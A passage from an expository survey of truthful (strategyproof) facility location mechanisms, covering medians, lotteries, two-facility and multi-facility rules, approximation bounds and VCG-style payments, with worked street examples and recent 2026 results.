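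Dictatorship can lead to a social cost far above the minimum. If the dictator lives at distance 1 from a spot where the other n − 1 residents all live, building at the dictator's home gives a social cost of n − 1, while building at that spot would give 1. Chan and colleagues report that on circles every deterministic truthful rule has a ratio for social cost that grows in proportion to n. A lottery avoids most of this excess. The planner draws one resident at random and builds where she reports. Her report matters only if she is drawn, and then the truth serves her best. In the example, the planner draws the lone resident with probability 1/n, giving a social cost of n − 1, and otherwise the social cost is 1, so the average is 2 − 2/n. Chan and colleagues give this as the rule's ratio on networks of any shape.

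### Why the maximum cost can double

On the street, the median has an approximation ratio of 2 for maximum cost, and no deterministic truthful rule has a lower one. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved this first, and *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2014) gives a very short version of the proof.

Suppose a truthful rule has a ratio below 2, and two residents live at 0 and 10. The best site is 5, with a maximum cost of 5, so the rule must keep the maximum cost below 10. It therefore builds strictly between the residents, say at 6. Now suppose the residents live at 0 and 6 instead. The rule must again build strictly between them, but the resident at 6 can bring the facility to her own location by reporting 10, because the reports then match those in the first case. The rule is therefore not truthful, and the same argument works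 for any site between 0 and 10.

To extend the proof to more residents, Procaccia and Tennenholtz put all the others at the midpoint of the first street. Any site between the outermost reports achieves a ratio of 2, so for this goal the planner does no worse in the worst case by ignoring everyone except one resident.

### A lottery that does better

Procaccia and Tennenholtz get a ratio below 2 with a lottery. The planner builds at the midpoint of the outermost reports with probability 1/2, and at the leftmost or rightmost report with probability 1/4 each. On Street A the possible sites are 0, 5 and 10. The farthest resident is 10 away half of the time and 5 away the other half, so the maximum distance averages 7.5, which is 3/2 of the optimal 5. The ratio is the same on every street where the residents don't all live at one point.

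The table shows what happens when the resident at 10 tries different reports.

| Her report | Possible sites | Her average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 4, 8 | 6 |
| 10 (true) | 0, 5, 10 | 5 |
| 14 | 0, 7, 14 | 5 |
| 20 | 0, 10, 20 | 5 |
| 30 | 0, 15, 30 | 10 |

Exaggerating does not help a resident. If she pushes one end outward by δ, the midpoint moves by δ/2, so it gets at most δ/2 closer to her. The planner builds at the midpoint half of the time, so this shortens her average distance to the facility by at most δ/4. But the end moves δ further from her, and the planner builds there a quarter of the time, which adds δ/4 and cancels any gain. Only the resident at an end can pull that end inward, and doing so moves both that end and the midpoint away from her.

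The choice of 1/4 follows from the same calculation. If each end had probability p, an agent who exaggerated by a small δ would reduce their expected distance to the facility by up to (1 − 2p)δ/2 and increase it by pδ, so the lottery is truthful only if p is at least 1/4. The ratio is 1 + 2p, so the planner wants the smallest p that keeps the lottery truthful.

No other truthful lottery has a lower ratio. If two residents live at 0 and 1, their distances to the facility add up to at least 1 wherever it goes, so at least one of them, say the one at 1, has an average distance of 1/2 or more. If that resident lives at 2 instead, the facility must still be at least 1/2 from the point 1 on average, because otherwise a resident who lives at 1 would report 2. The point 1 is now the midpoint, and a facility at some distance from the midpoint makes the farther resident travel 1 plus that distance.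 The maximum cost therefore averages at least 3/2, while the optimum is 1.

The guarantee gives the resident at 10 no positive reason to be honest, because she does equally well on average with any report from 10 to 20. If she reports 20, the true maximum cost averages 12.5 instead of 7.5. The lie also doubles the chance that the facility is placed at her location, from 1/4 to 1/2, which will tempt anyone who cares more about that than about her average distance. The planner can't fix this by requiring a lottery that remains truthful once the draw is known, because such lotteries cannot improve on 2 by any fixed amount, as Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) recall in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*.

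Barak and Talgam-Cohen also question how theorists score lotteries. The 3/2 comes from taking the worst-served resident's distance after each draw and averaging over draws. The planner could instead calculate each resident's average distance and take the highest. By that measure, a coin flip between the leftmost and rightmost reports is optimal. On Street A, everyone's average distance is 5, which is the lowest the maximum can be. The coin flip is also truthful, because exaggerating only moves one of the two possible sites further away. This measure makes sense for something that moves often, such as a weekly market, because the distances average out over time. It makes less sense for a library that will stand for fifty years, because a single draw leaves a resident 10 away for all that time.

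A planner may also want a compromise between the two goals. Feigenbaum and colleagues raise each distance to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. This gives the social cost when p is 1 and approaches the maximum cost as p grows. The median's ratio is 2 to the power 1 − 1/p, or about 1.41 when p is 2, and no deterministic truthful rule does better. Lotteries improve on this when p is 2, as they do for the maximum cost. But when p is a whole number above 2, Feigenbaum and colleagues show that no lottery can beat the median's ratio if it chooses, with fixed probabilities, among the reports of particular residents, the reports of particular rank and the optimal site. All the lotteries that researchers had proposed for such goals were of this kind.

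### From the street to the map

If residents can live anywhere in the plane, rather than along a single street, and distance is a straight line, a planner can keep social cost low by taking the medians of the east-west and north-south coordinates. This rule is truthful but, unlike the median on a street, not always optimal. Its approximation ratio is √2, the best for any deterministic truthful rule. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, cite a recent result that rotating the axes by a random angle before taking the medians lowers the ratio to 4/π, or about 1.27.

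For maximum cost, building where one chosen resident reports still gives a ratio of 2, and no deterministic rule can do better. Until 2026, it was unclear how much a lottery could help. The best known lottery mixed the average of all reports with a random resident's report. Its ratio was 2 − 1/n for n residents, which is close to 2 when there are many residents. Known proofs ruled out only ratios below 1.118.

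For two residents, a lottery achieves a ratio of √2 on a map, lower than the 3/2 that is the best possible on a street. The lottery takes the square that has the two reports at opposite corners and places the facility at one of the other two corners, chosen by a coin flip. If the residents are a distance d apart, each is d/√2 from the facility at either corner, and the optimum is d/2. Gomes, Klumper and colleagues (2026) published this lottery in July in *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms*. Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026) found it independently in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, and they point out that it refutes a conjecture that the facility should lie on the line between the two residents.

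Nguyễn and colleagues use a quarter turn to prove that lying doesn't help. Suppose the residents live at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the second one lies. The square changes, but (0, 0) is still one of its corners. A quarter turn around that corner moves one possible site onto the other and moves her home from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Her distance to the first site therefore equals the distance from (0, 1) to the second. Her distances to the two sites add up to the length of a path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) through the second site, which is at least √2. Her average distance is therefore at least 1/√2, which is what she gets by telling the truth.

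### Building off the street

If the planner can build beside the street, the same idea gives a rule that needs no lottery. The planner starts at the midpoint of the two outermost reports and moves away from the street at a right angle, by half the distance between those reports. On Street A, this puts the facility 5 units to the side of point 5. The residents at 0 and 10 are each about 7.1 units away, compared with an optimum of 5, so the ratio is again √2.

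A resident at x who faces outermost reports a and b has a squared distance of

((x − a)² + (x − b)²) / 2.

To lower her distance from the facility, she would have to bring one of the outermost reports closer to herself. If she lives between her neighbours' outermost reports, she can only push them further out. If she lives beyond them, an honest report already makes one of the two terms zero, and no report can bring the other end nearer. When the resident at 10 reports 20, the facility moves level with her home but also 10 units off the street, so her distance rises from 7.1 to 10. The facility's distance from the street discourages false reports as a payment would, but it burdens every resident and provides no revenue to anyone.

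Gomes and colleagues call this approach output augmentation. Their example is a radio antenna that serves subscribers along a road but need not stand on it. They prove that no deterministic truthful rule does better in this setting. Nguyễn and colleagues show that lotteries don't do better either, at least if moving, turning or rescaling the map always moves, turns or rescales the planner's choice in the same way. For residents spread over a plane and a facility that can be placed above it, both groups give a rule with a ratio of √3, or about 1.73, though such a placement would probably be impractical for a library.

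When residents live on a circle, it also helps to let the facility go anywhere in the plane. For this setting, Gomes and colleagues found a lottery with an approximation ratio of 3/2 that gives neither individuals nor groups a reason to lie. Their example is an offshore wind platform serving towns along a curved coast.

### Many residents on a map

With many residents and no extra dimension, the 2026 results are mostly negative. Gomes and colleagues begin with an equilateral triangle whose corners are each at distance 1 from its centre, and place a third of the residents at each corner. Wherever the facility goes, its distances to the three corners add up to at least 3, so some corner is at least 1 from the facility on average.

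The next step spreads the residents of that corner evenly around a circle of radius √3, which is centred on the corner and passes through the other two. The residents move one at a time. Each move is a lie that someone living at the corner could have told, so in a truthful lottery no move can bring the facility closer to the corner on average. The facility's average distance from the centre of the circle is therefore still at least 1. Wherever the facility is, some resident lives almost exactly on the opposite side of the circle, and her distance from it is about √3 plus the facility's distance from the centre. The maximum cost therefore averages about √3 + 1 or more, while a facility at the centre would give √3. For large populations, the ratio is at least 1.577.

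Barak and Talgam-Cohen raised this bound to about 1.605, as did Nguyễn and colleagues separately. In the proof by Nguyễn and colleagues, the residents start at two points, and those at the worse-served point then spread out to form the triangle. This keeps the facility at least 1/2 from the triangle's centre on average, so the worst corner is at least 1.049 away instead of 1.

Hastings and Ivkov repeat the trick many times in spaces with many dimensions. At each stage they take the residents at the worst-served point and split them among new points one unit away, in directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. The facility can't be near all the new points, and by Pythagoras's theorem its squared average distance from the worst of them grows by almost 1 per stage. After T stages it is roughly √T from somebody. But all the residents still fit inside a ball with a radius of about √T/2, so the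 ratio approaches 2. With a more careful choice of step sizes, Hastings and Ivkov show that in d dimensions every truthful lottery has a ratio of at least

2 − e^(−Θ(√d)) − O(n^(−2/(d−1))),

where Θ and O hide constants. The first correction shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The second shrinks slowly as the population grows: in 11 dimensions, it takes 32 times as many residents to halve it. So the result doesn't rule out a useful lottery for a small committee. It does rule out any lottery that beats 2 by a fixed margin for all populations and dimensions.

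The table collects the ratios for maximum cost.

| Setting | Lower bound for truthful rules | Best known truthful rule |
|---|---|---|
| Street, no lottery | 2 | 2 |
| Street, lottery | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Residents on a street, facility beside it, no lottery | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Plane, many residents, lottery | 1.605 | Just under 2 |
| Many dimensions, many residents, lottery | Approaches 2 | 2 |

High dimensions arise when a council settles a dozen budget lines at once, not when a town places a library. For the library, the row for the plane matters most, and the gap in that row is still wide. Nguyễn and colleagues improved the best lottery to 2 − (3 − √2)/(n + 2), but this is still 1.998 with 1,000 residents.

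### Starting from a guess

Before anyone reports, a planner often has information, such as an old census or a map of bus journeys, that may suggest the best site but can't be guaranteed to be right. Agrawal and colleagues introduced facility location with such predictions in 2022. The planner uses the prediction only to choose among truthful rules, not to check anyone's report.

On a street, the planner can build at the guess if it lies between the outermost reports, and otherwise at the outermost report nearer to it. This is the third rule in the table of phantom reports, with n − 1 phantoms at the guess, so it is truthful for the same reason as the median. But the planner must choose the guess before reading the reports, or residents could influence it.

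If the guess is the true midpoint, the maximum cost is optimal. If it is wrong, the facility is still between the outermost residents, so the ratio is at most 2. If the guess is off by e and the outermost residents are 2r apart, the facility is at most e from the midpoint, so the ratio is also at most 1 + e/r. On Street A, r is 5. A guess of 6 gives a maximum cost of 6 and a ratio of 1.2, while a guess of 50 puts the facility at 10 and gives a ratio of 2.

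Using the guess instead of the median does not raise the worst-case ratio for maximum cost, which is 2 for both. The lottery has a ratio of 3/2 however little the planner knows, so the guess is sure to do at least as well only if its error is no more than half of r. On Street A, that means a guess between 2.5 and 7.5. The planner also gives up the median's low social cost. With a guess of 5, the social cost on Street A is 13 instead of 10, and the difference would be much larger if many more residents lived at 0.

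A bad guess can do more harm on a map than on a line. The planner can apply the same rule to each coordinate separately, which keeps the facility inside the smallest upright rectangle around the reports. The rule is still truthful, and a perfect guess still gives the optimum. But a bad guess can send the facility to a corner of the rectangle, far from some residents. Suppose the residents live at (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.71, 0.71), all about 1 from the best site at (0, 0), and the guess lies far to the southwest. The facility then goes to (−1, −1), and the third resident travels 2.41. If the planner had ignored the guess and built at any one resident's report, nobody would have travelled more than 2.

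## Placing several facilities with neither money nor verification

With two facilities, placing each one at the median of its group still gives residents no reason to lie if the groups are fixed. But a resident can gain by misreporting her location to change which group she belongs to, as the resident at 4 did on Street B, where the others live at 0, 0 and 10.

A planner with neither money nor verification must therefore accept a higher social cost. The increase depends mostly on whether the planner is willing to choose the sites by lottery.

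### Building at the two ends

The planner can stop residents from influencing the division by fixing two ranks in advance, such as second from the left and second from the right, and building at the reports with those ranks. Any such rule is truthful, because a resident who lies can push either facility only away from herself. But almost all of these rules can fail badly. If a rule never uses the rightmost report, and one resident lives at 10 while all the others live at 0, it builds both facilities at 0. The resident at 10 then travels 10, although nobody would have to travel if the facilities were at 0 and 10.

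The leftmost and rightmost reports are the only pair that avoids this problem. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed building a facility at each, a rule known as *two-extremes*. On Street B, these happen to be the best sites, 0 and 10.

The two-extremes rule has an approximation ratio of n − 2 for social cost. We can show that it is never worse by grouping the residents according to which of the two best sites they would use. In each group, the distance between the outermost members is at most the group's total cost at the best sites. Under two-extremes, one outermost member of each group travels nothing, and the others travel at most that distance. Since a group has at most n − 1 members, at most n − 2 of them travel.

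The ratio can be that high. Suppose one resident lives at 0, 98 live at 1 and one lives at 1,000. Building at 1 and 1,000 gives a total travel distance of 1, but two-extremes builds at 0 and 1,000, so 98 people each travel 1. For maximum cost, Chan and colleagues give the rule's ratio as 2, the best possible for a deterministic truthful rule.

### Why no other deterministic rule does better

Procaccia and Tennenholtz conjectured that every deterministic truthful rule for two facilities has a ratio for social cost that grows in proportion to n. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Asymptotically Optimal Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Games*, with a lower bound of (n − 1)/2. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012) then found the exact best ratio in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* by characterizing the deterministic truthful rules with a bounded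 ratio, meaning one that has some limit for each number of residents and facilities. With two facilities and at least five residents, every such rule either always builds at the two ends or has a dictator, a resident whose reported location always gets a facility.

One rule with a dictator measures the distance from the dictator to the farthest resident on each side. The second facility goes on the side with the larger distance, at either that distance from the dictator or twice the smaller one, whichever is greater. If the resident at 4 is the dictator on Street B, the distances are 4 and 6, so the second facility goes 8 to her right, at 12, where nobody lives. The social cost is 10 instead of 4.

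Overshooting gives the residents at 0 no reason to lie. If the planner built at the farther end, one of them could report −2.1, which would make the left end the farther one and put a facility 2.1 from her home. Under the actual rule, the planner would respond to that report by building at −8. The dictator's facility would be closer to her, so she would use that one and gain nothing by lying.

Making one resident a dictator does not lower the ratio below n − 2. On the street with 98 residents at 1, the dictator could be the resident at 0. The resident at 1,000 then has a very long walk if the other facility is close to the crowd, and otherwise the 98 residents each travel 1 to the dictator's facility. Two-extremes is therefore the best deterministic truthful rule for social cost, and the only one with a bounded ratio that treats residents alike.

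The proof that no other rules exist begins with three residents, one of whom lives far from the other two. A bounded ratio forces the planner to give the isolated resident one facility and place the other somewhere between the remaining two. For that pair, the placement is a truthful single-facility rule, so it takes the median of their two reports and a phantom. Fotakis and Tzamos show that the phantom must be at one extreme or the other. Otherwise, on some streets, two residents would each be guaranteed a facility at their own door, even if they were close neighbours and the third lived far away. A phantom on the far side of the pair leads to two-extremes, and one on the near side leads to a dictator. With exactly three residents, a rule can switch between the two according to the order in which the residents live along the street, but with five or more it cannot.

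The same paper shows that two facilities are harder to place on a network than on a street. The median works for one facility on any network without loops, but no deterministic truthful rule for two facilities has a bounded ratio when three long streets meet at a crossroads, even with only three residents.

### Three facilities without a lottery

Fotakis and Tzamos prove that with three or more facilities, even on a single street, no deterministic truthful rule that treats residents alike has a bounded ratio. This holds even if there is only one more resident than there are facilities.

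Suppose such a rule for three facilities had a ratio below 10, and take residents at 0, 10, 310 and 311. The best plan costs 1, with the residents at 310 and 311 sharing a facility. The rule must also make them share, since any other arrangement costs at least 10. Suppose it builds their facility at 311. (A mirror-image argument covers 310, and if the site is in between, we can move the resident at 311 to it.)

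The resident at 310 cannot get a facility at her home, so the sites she can obtain have a gap there. The gap starts at some point l to her left and ends no further right than 311. It cannot start to the left of 109, because a resident at 210 would then be more than 100 from any site she could obtain, while the best plan for residents at 0, 10, 210 and 311 has a total distance of only 10.

Suppose the resident at 310 moves to a point just to the right of l. The nearest site she can obtain is l, so the rule builds there. The resident at 311 then moves to l. The facility at l must stay, because otherwise a resident at l could get it back by reporting 311. The two residents again form a close pair, far from the others. When the pair was at 310 and 311, the rule chose the right-hand member. Fotakis and Tzamos show that it must still do so after the pair moves left, just as a median with a phantom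 at 311 or beyond would. The rule therefore builds both at l and at the point just to its right. That leaves one facility for the residents at 0 and 10, so the social cost is at least 10, while the best plan has a social cost of less than 1.

The argument works with any number in place of 10, so the ratio has no upper bound. It requires the rule to treat residents alike, because the argument swaps the two right-hand residents. It also requires each resident to care only about her nearest facility. *Distributed Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location* (Deligkas, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) studies residents who vote in districts and care about their total distance to all k facilities, and gives deterministic truthful rules with a ratio of at most 3 + 2/k.

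### Lotteries for two facilities

Lotteries avoid most of this loss. Under the *Proportional mechanism* of Lu and colleagues, the planner draws one resident with equal probability and builds at her reported location. The planner then draws a second resident, with probability proportional to her distance from the first, and builds at her reported location too. The rule is truthful in expectation, and its ratio for social cost is 4 for any number of residents. It works on any street network as well as on a map.

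On Street B, the average social cost is 5.23, compared with an optimum of 4. The resident at 4 is 2.20 from a facility on average, and if she reports 5.1, her average distance rises to 2.64. When the first draw picks someone at 0, the lie raises her chance of being drawn second from 29% to 34%, but if she is drawn, the facility opens 1.1 from her home instead of at it.

The best known ratio was 4 until August 2026, when Ma and Peng (2026) lowered it to 11/3, or about 3.667, in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. They introduced a second lottery, *Global Pair*, which draws both residents at once, with probability proportional to the distance between them. This amounts to running the Proportional mechanism with a first draw that is more likely to pick residents who live far from everyone else.

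Global Pair also has a ratio of 4, but it does badly on different streets from the other lottery. The table shows the ratio each lottery approaches on two kinds of street as the crowds grow.

| Street | Proportional | Global Pair |
|---|---|---|
| A large crowd at 0, one resident at 1, one resident extremely far away | 4 | 3 |
| One resident at 0, equally large crowds at 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 |

On the first street, the Proportional mechanism occasionally draws the resident at 1 first, and the whole crowd then has to walk. Global Pair rarely places a facility at 1, because the great majority of pairs include a member of the crowd. On the second street, Global Pair places a facility at 0 too often, because the resident there is far from everyone else.

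Ma and Peng measure the difference with a number h between 0 and 1, called dispersion. It is close to 0 if residents live much closer to their best facility than the two facilities are to each other, and close to 1 if those who have to travel live about as far from their facility as the facilities are from each other. On any street, the ratio is at most 4 − h/2 for the Proportional mechanism and 3 + h for Global Pair. If the planner runs Proportional with probability 2/3 and Global Pair with probability 1/3, h cancels out and the bound is 11/3. The planner must fix these probabilities before seeing any reports, and the mixture is then truthful because both mechanisms are.

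Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, independently found the same pair of lotteries and analysed them more closely for a street, where the Proportional mechanism's ratio is at most 4 − 0.928h. The best fixed mixture of the two on a street uses the Proportional mechanism about 52% of the time and has a ratio of (74 + 4√3)/23, or about 3.519.

The guarantee of 11/3 also holds on a map with straight-line distances and on networks without loops, but not on every network. Under Global Pair, a lie can help a resident by making the planner more likely to draw a pair that includes her, but it also hurts her because such a pair no longer places a facility at her home. Ma and Peng show that the harm is at least as great as the help if distances satisfy Ptolemy's inequality, under which, for any four points, the product of the two diagonals is at most the sum of the products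 of opposite sides. Some networks with loops violate this inequality, and Ma and Peng found a profitable lie on one with five junctions and 14 residents.

They also proved that no truthful lottery for two facilities can have a ratio below (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207, which improved on the previous lower bound of 1.045. Suppose 1,000 residents live at 0, 586 at 1 and 1,000 at 2, and let d be the lottery's average distance from 1 to the nearest facility. The best plan builds at 0 and 2, for a total distance of 586. Moving a facility toward 1 takes it away from the residents at 0 or 2, so the lottery's expected total distance is at least 586d + 1,000(1 − d).

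Suppose that one of the residents at 1 reports a place extremely far away. If that report were true, the best plan would build one facility there and the other at 1, for a total travel distance of 2,000. The second facility must still be at least d from 1 on average, or the resident would have gained by lying. The 585 people still living at 1 each travel at least that far, so the total is at least 2,000 + 585d. Increasing d lowers the first ratio but raises the second. The larger of the two is smallest when d is about 0.71, where both are about 1.207.

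The gap between 1.207 and 3.519 is wide, so a much better lottery may exist.

### Lotteries for three facilities

Lu and colleagues found that the natural extension of the Proportional mechanism, adding a third draw, is not truthful. They gave another lottery for three facilities, whose ratio grows in proportion to the number of residents, and asked whether a constant ratio was possible. Two papers from August 2026 concluded that it is.

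Jia's *Product-Gap mechanism* extends Global Pair. The planner draws a set of three residents with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between neighbouring reports in the set. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) extends the Proportional mechanism instead. Under its *Random-Anchor Volume mechanism*, the planner draws one resident, the anchor, with equal chances for all, then draws two more with probability proportional to the product of the gaps among the three.

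Suppose residents live at 0, 1, 4 and 7, and there are three facilities to place. In the best plan, the residents at 0 and 1 share a facility, and the total distance residents travel is 1.

| Facilities | Product of gaps | Product-Gap probability | Random-Anchor Volume probability | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10% | 10.9% | 3 |
| 0, 1, 7 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 20% | 21.0% | 3 |
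| 0, 4, 7 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 40% | 37.9% | 1 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 30% | 30.2% | 1 |

The average social cost is 1.6 under Product-Gap and about 1.64 under Random-Anchor Volume. Both lotteries usually choose residents who live far apart, because one small gap makes the whole product small.

This is also why the ratios stay bounded. The planner leaves out a remote group of residents only if it draws two people from the same neighbourhood. If the remote group is ten times further away, its members lose ten times as much when this happens, but it happens only about a tenth as often. The ratio for social cost is 6 under Product-Gap and at most 8 under Random-Anchor Volume. Product-Gap's ratio comes close to 6 if one resident lives at 0 and equally large crowds live at 1, 2 and 3.

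Jia also describes Product-Gap as a random division of the street. The planner cuts the street at two of the gaps between neighbouring residents, then draws one resident from each of the three blocks, with equal chances within a block. Cuts are more likely at wide gaps and where they leave blocks of similar size. With residents at 0, 1, 4 and 7, the planner makes the natural division into {0, 1}, {4} and {7} with probability 60%. The original difficulty was that a deterministic planner cannot get residents to reveal the right division truthfully. This lottery makes that division likely without giving anyone a reason to lie.

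Suppose the resident at 1 reports 1.1. Under Product-Gap, her chance of being left out falls from 40% to 39.5%. But when the planner draws her, the facility is 0.1 from her home, so her average distance rises from 0.4 to 0.455. To prove that no lie on any street reduces the liar's average distance, Jia compares the lie's gain with its loss and removes the other residents one by one, starting with the one nearest to the liar. Putting a resident back never makes the lie more attractive, and a lie gains nothing when there are fewer than three others. Aziz and colleagues fix the anchor and sort the possible draws into groups of three, in which losses from two draws offset any gain from the third.

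Aziz and colleagues state that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the Random-Anchor Volume mechanism and then proved their paper's results during a long exchange with them. They say they mainly asked the relevant questions and turned the material into a paper, and that they verified all the proofs. Their paper also defines Product-Gap under another name. When they asked the system whether Product-Gap was truthful for three facilities, it produced an argument for this, which they did not pursue. Jia's paper contains a proof that Product-Gap is truthful in this case. Jia used AI tools for the writing and to work out parts of the proofs in detail, but attributes Product-Gap and the underlying ideas to human work.

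### Why both lotteries fail with four facilities

Both mechanisms extend to any number k of facilities by multiplying k − 1 gaps. If everyone is honest, the ratio is 2k for Product-Gap and at most 4(k − 1) for Random-Anchor Volume. But with four or more facilities, neither mechanism is truthful.

The profitable lie depends on neighbours who live at exactly the same place as the liar. If she reports truthfully, the planner never draws her together with one of them, because the distance between them is zero. If she reports a place a tiny distance h away, such draws become possible. They do her no harm, since her neighbour's facility is where she actually lives, and they make the harmful draws less likely.

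The example by Aziz and colleagues has an anchor at 0. The liar lives at 1 with 100 neighbours, and one more resident lives at 2. Just to the left of 0 there are 100 groups of residents, each twice as large as the one before and half as far from 0. Let m be the number of neighbours, and define three totals:

- A is the weight of all draws that include nobody who lives at 1. Each of them leaves the liar 1 from the nearest facility.
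- P is the weight of the draws that include one particular resident at 1 and none of the others there.
- R is the weight, divided by h, of the new draws that include the liar and one particular neighbour.

If m is large, the total weight of all draws is about mP, so her average distance is about A/(mP) when she is honest. The lie adds harmless draws with total weight mRh, which lowers the average by about ARh/(mP²). It also leaves her at distance h from a facility in the draws that include her but no neighbour, which raises the average by about h/m. She therefore gains by lying if AR is greater than P².

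The next table gives the totals for this street with three and with four facilities, for very large numbers of neighbours and groups.

| | Three facilities | Four facilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| P | 2 | 1.5 |
| R | 1 | 2 |
| AR/P² | 0.63 | 1.04 |

With three facilities the lie hurts the liar on balance, but with four it helps slightly. When the planner draws the anchor at random, Aziz and colleagues make the lie beneficial by adding many more residents at 0, so that the anchor is usually there. Jia uses almost the same street, shifted by one unit, to show that Product-Gap fails. Both papers extend the result to more facilities by adding residents so far away that each is almost certain to get a facility.

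These examples prove that the rules are not truthful, but they do not show that lying would be a problem in a real town. In the example with a fixed anchor, reporting 1.001 instead of 1 lowers the liar's average distance by about 0.00000002, which is a fiftieth of a millimetre if one unit is a kilometre. The groups to the left of 0 also contain more than 10³⁰ people. Neither paper finds the largest possible gain on a street of ordinary size. That figure would matter more to a planner considering one of these lotteries for four libraries.

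### What remains for four or more facilities

A planner who insists on exact truthfulness can use the *Equal Cost mechanism* from *Strategyproof Facility Location for Concave Cost Functions* (Fotakis and Tzamos, 2013), which works for any number of facilities. To place k facilities, the planner finds the smallest ℓ such that k separate intervals of length ℓ cover all the reports, and then tosses a coin. On heads, the planner builds at the left end of the first interval, the right end of the second, the left end of the third and so on. On tails, the planner builds at the opposite ends.

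For residents at 0, 1, 4 and 7 and three facilities, ℓ is 1, and the intervals can run from 0 to 1, from 4 to 5 and from 7 to 8. The planner builds at 0, 5 and 7 or at 1, 4 and 8, with equal probability. Each resident travels 1 under one placement and 0 under the other, so everyone's average distance is 1/2.

Every resident has the same average distance, ℓ/2, because her distances to the two ends of her interval add up to ℓ. A lie that makes the intervals longer increases her average distance. If a lie makes them shorter, they no longer cover her home, because otherwise the planner would have used the shorter length when she told the truth. Her home is then outside every interval by at least as much as the intervals shrank, so her average distance is no lower than before. Fotakis and Tzamos show that groups cannot gain by lying either.

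The average distance under Equal Cost, ℓ/2, is also the lowest possible maximum cost. Nobody ever travels more than ℓ, so its ratio for maximum cost is at most 2 for any number of facilities. For social cost the ratio is at most n, because all n residents travel ℓ/2 on average and even the best plan makes somebody travel at least that far. Residents travel this average distance even in a town where only one pair of neighbours has to share a facility and everyone else could have one at the door.

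The mechanism can also handle travel costs that rise more and more slowly with distance, as when people walk short distances but drive long ones. A more elaborate draw must then replace the coin toss to equalize everyone's average cost again. Many lotteries are truthful only if cost is proportional to distance. For example, Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery for one facility stops being truthful if cost is the square root of distance.

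The table collects the best known ratios of truthful rules for social cost on a street.

| Facilities | Without a lottery, residents treated alike | With a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | n − 2 | 3.519 |
| 3 | No bounded ratio | 6 |
| 4 or more | No bounded ratio | n |

When there are many facilities and exactly one more resident than facilities, a lottery by Fotakis and Tzamos does better. It builds at every report but one and has a ratio of 2. A planner who can charge residents, or make a resident use the facility built at her own report, can also do better. Otherwise, it is unknown whether any truthful lottery for four or more facilities has a ratio that does not grow with the number of residents. Aziz and colleagues suggest looking for a function of the gaps other than their product.

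## Setting payments so that no lie pays

A planner who can charge residents can return to the optimal rules, placing one facility at the midpoint to minimize the maximum cost, or two at the best pair of sites to minimize the social cost. Both rules pass Rochet's test, so there are charges that make them truthful. The planner still has to calculate those charges from the reports.

### A charge for moving the facility

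Under the midpoint rule, the planner can charge each resident the distance her report moved the facility. On Street A, with residents at 0, 2 and 10, the facility goes to 5. Without the resident at 10, it would go to 1, so she pays 4.

| Resident | Site without her | Distance | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The planner collects 5 in total. On any street, only the outermost resident at each end pays, and she pays half the distance to the next resident.

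No agent can gain by lying. Let x be an agent's true location and m the site the planner would choose without her. If her report brings the facility to y, she travels |y − x| and pays |y − m|. By the triangle inequality, these add up to at least |x − m|, whatever she reports. If she reports honestly, the total is exactly |x − m|, because the facility either stays at m or moves part of the way toward her, so y lies between m and x.

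The resident at 10 therefore has a combined travel distance and payment of 9, the distance from her home to point 1. If she reports 20, the planner puts the facility at her home, but she pays 9. If she reports 2, the facility stays at 1, so she pays nothing but travels 9. The total is the same for every report from 0 to 20. The charge removes her reason to lie but gives her no reason to be honest, and she would do just as well if she didn't answer the planner at all.

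This matters to the planner because it also affects the other residents. A report of 20 makes the resident at 0 travel 10 instead of 5.

### Whether other charges could break the tie

As the deviation graph showed, a report of 20 must cost exactly 5 more than a report of 10. The resident at 10 is then indifferent between the two reports, and no other charge makes honesty strictly better here.

*Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2008) gives the general condition for all truthful charges to be the same, apart from an amount that doesn't depend on the resident's own report. This property is called *revenue equivalence*, after a theorem that many kinds of auction bring the seller the same average revenue. It holds if, for every two locations in a resident's graph, the lowest total weight of a route from the first to the second and the lowest total weight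 of a route back add up to zero. If they add up to more than zero for some pair, the planner can choose among charges that differ in other ways.

The midpoint rule has this property. If a resident lives to the right of all her neighbours, exaggerating her location slightly brings the facility closer to her by some distance. Someone who lived at the exaggerated location would lose the same distance by reporting the resident's true location. Each short round trip therefore has zero total weight, and short steps connect any two locations. So every truthful charge for the midpoint rule is the displacement charge plus an amount that depends only on the neighbours' reports and cannot influence her choice.

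The planner can break the tie by changing the rule slightly. With probability 1%, the planner ignores the midpoint, draws a resident at random, builds at the location she reports and charges nothing. Any resident who might be drawn now does strictly better by telling the truth. On Street A, this change raises the average maximum cost only from 5 to about 5.04.

### VCG payments for the social cost

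For the social cost, a general recipe exists. Economists call it the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or *VCG* mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973. The planner chooses the sites with the lowest social cost and charges each resident for the extra distance that her presence makes the others travel:

charge = others' total distance at the chosen sites − lowest total distance the others could have had without her.

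The planner calculates both terms from the reports. On Street B, with two facilities and residents at 0, 0, 4 and 10, the best sites are 0 and 10.

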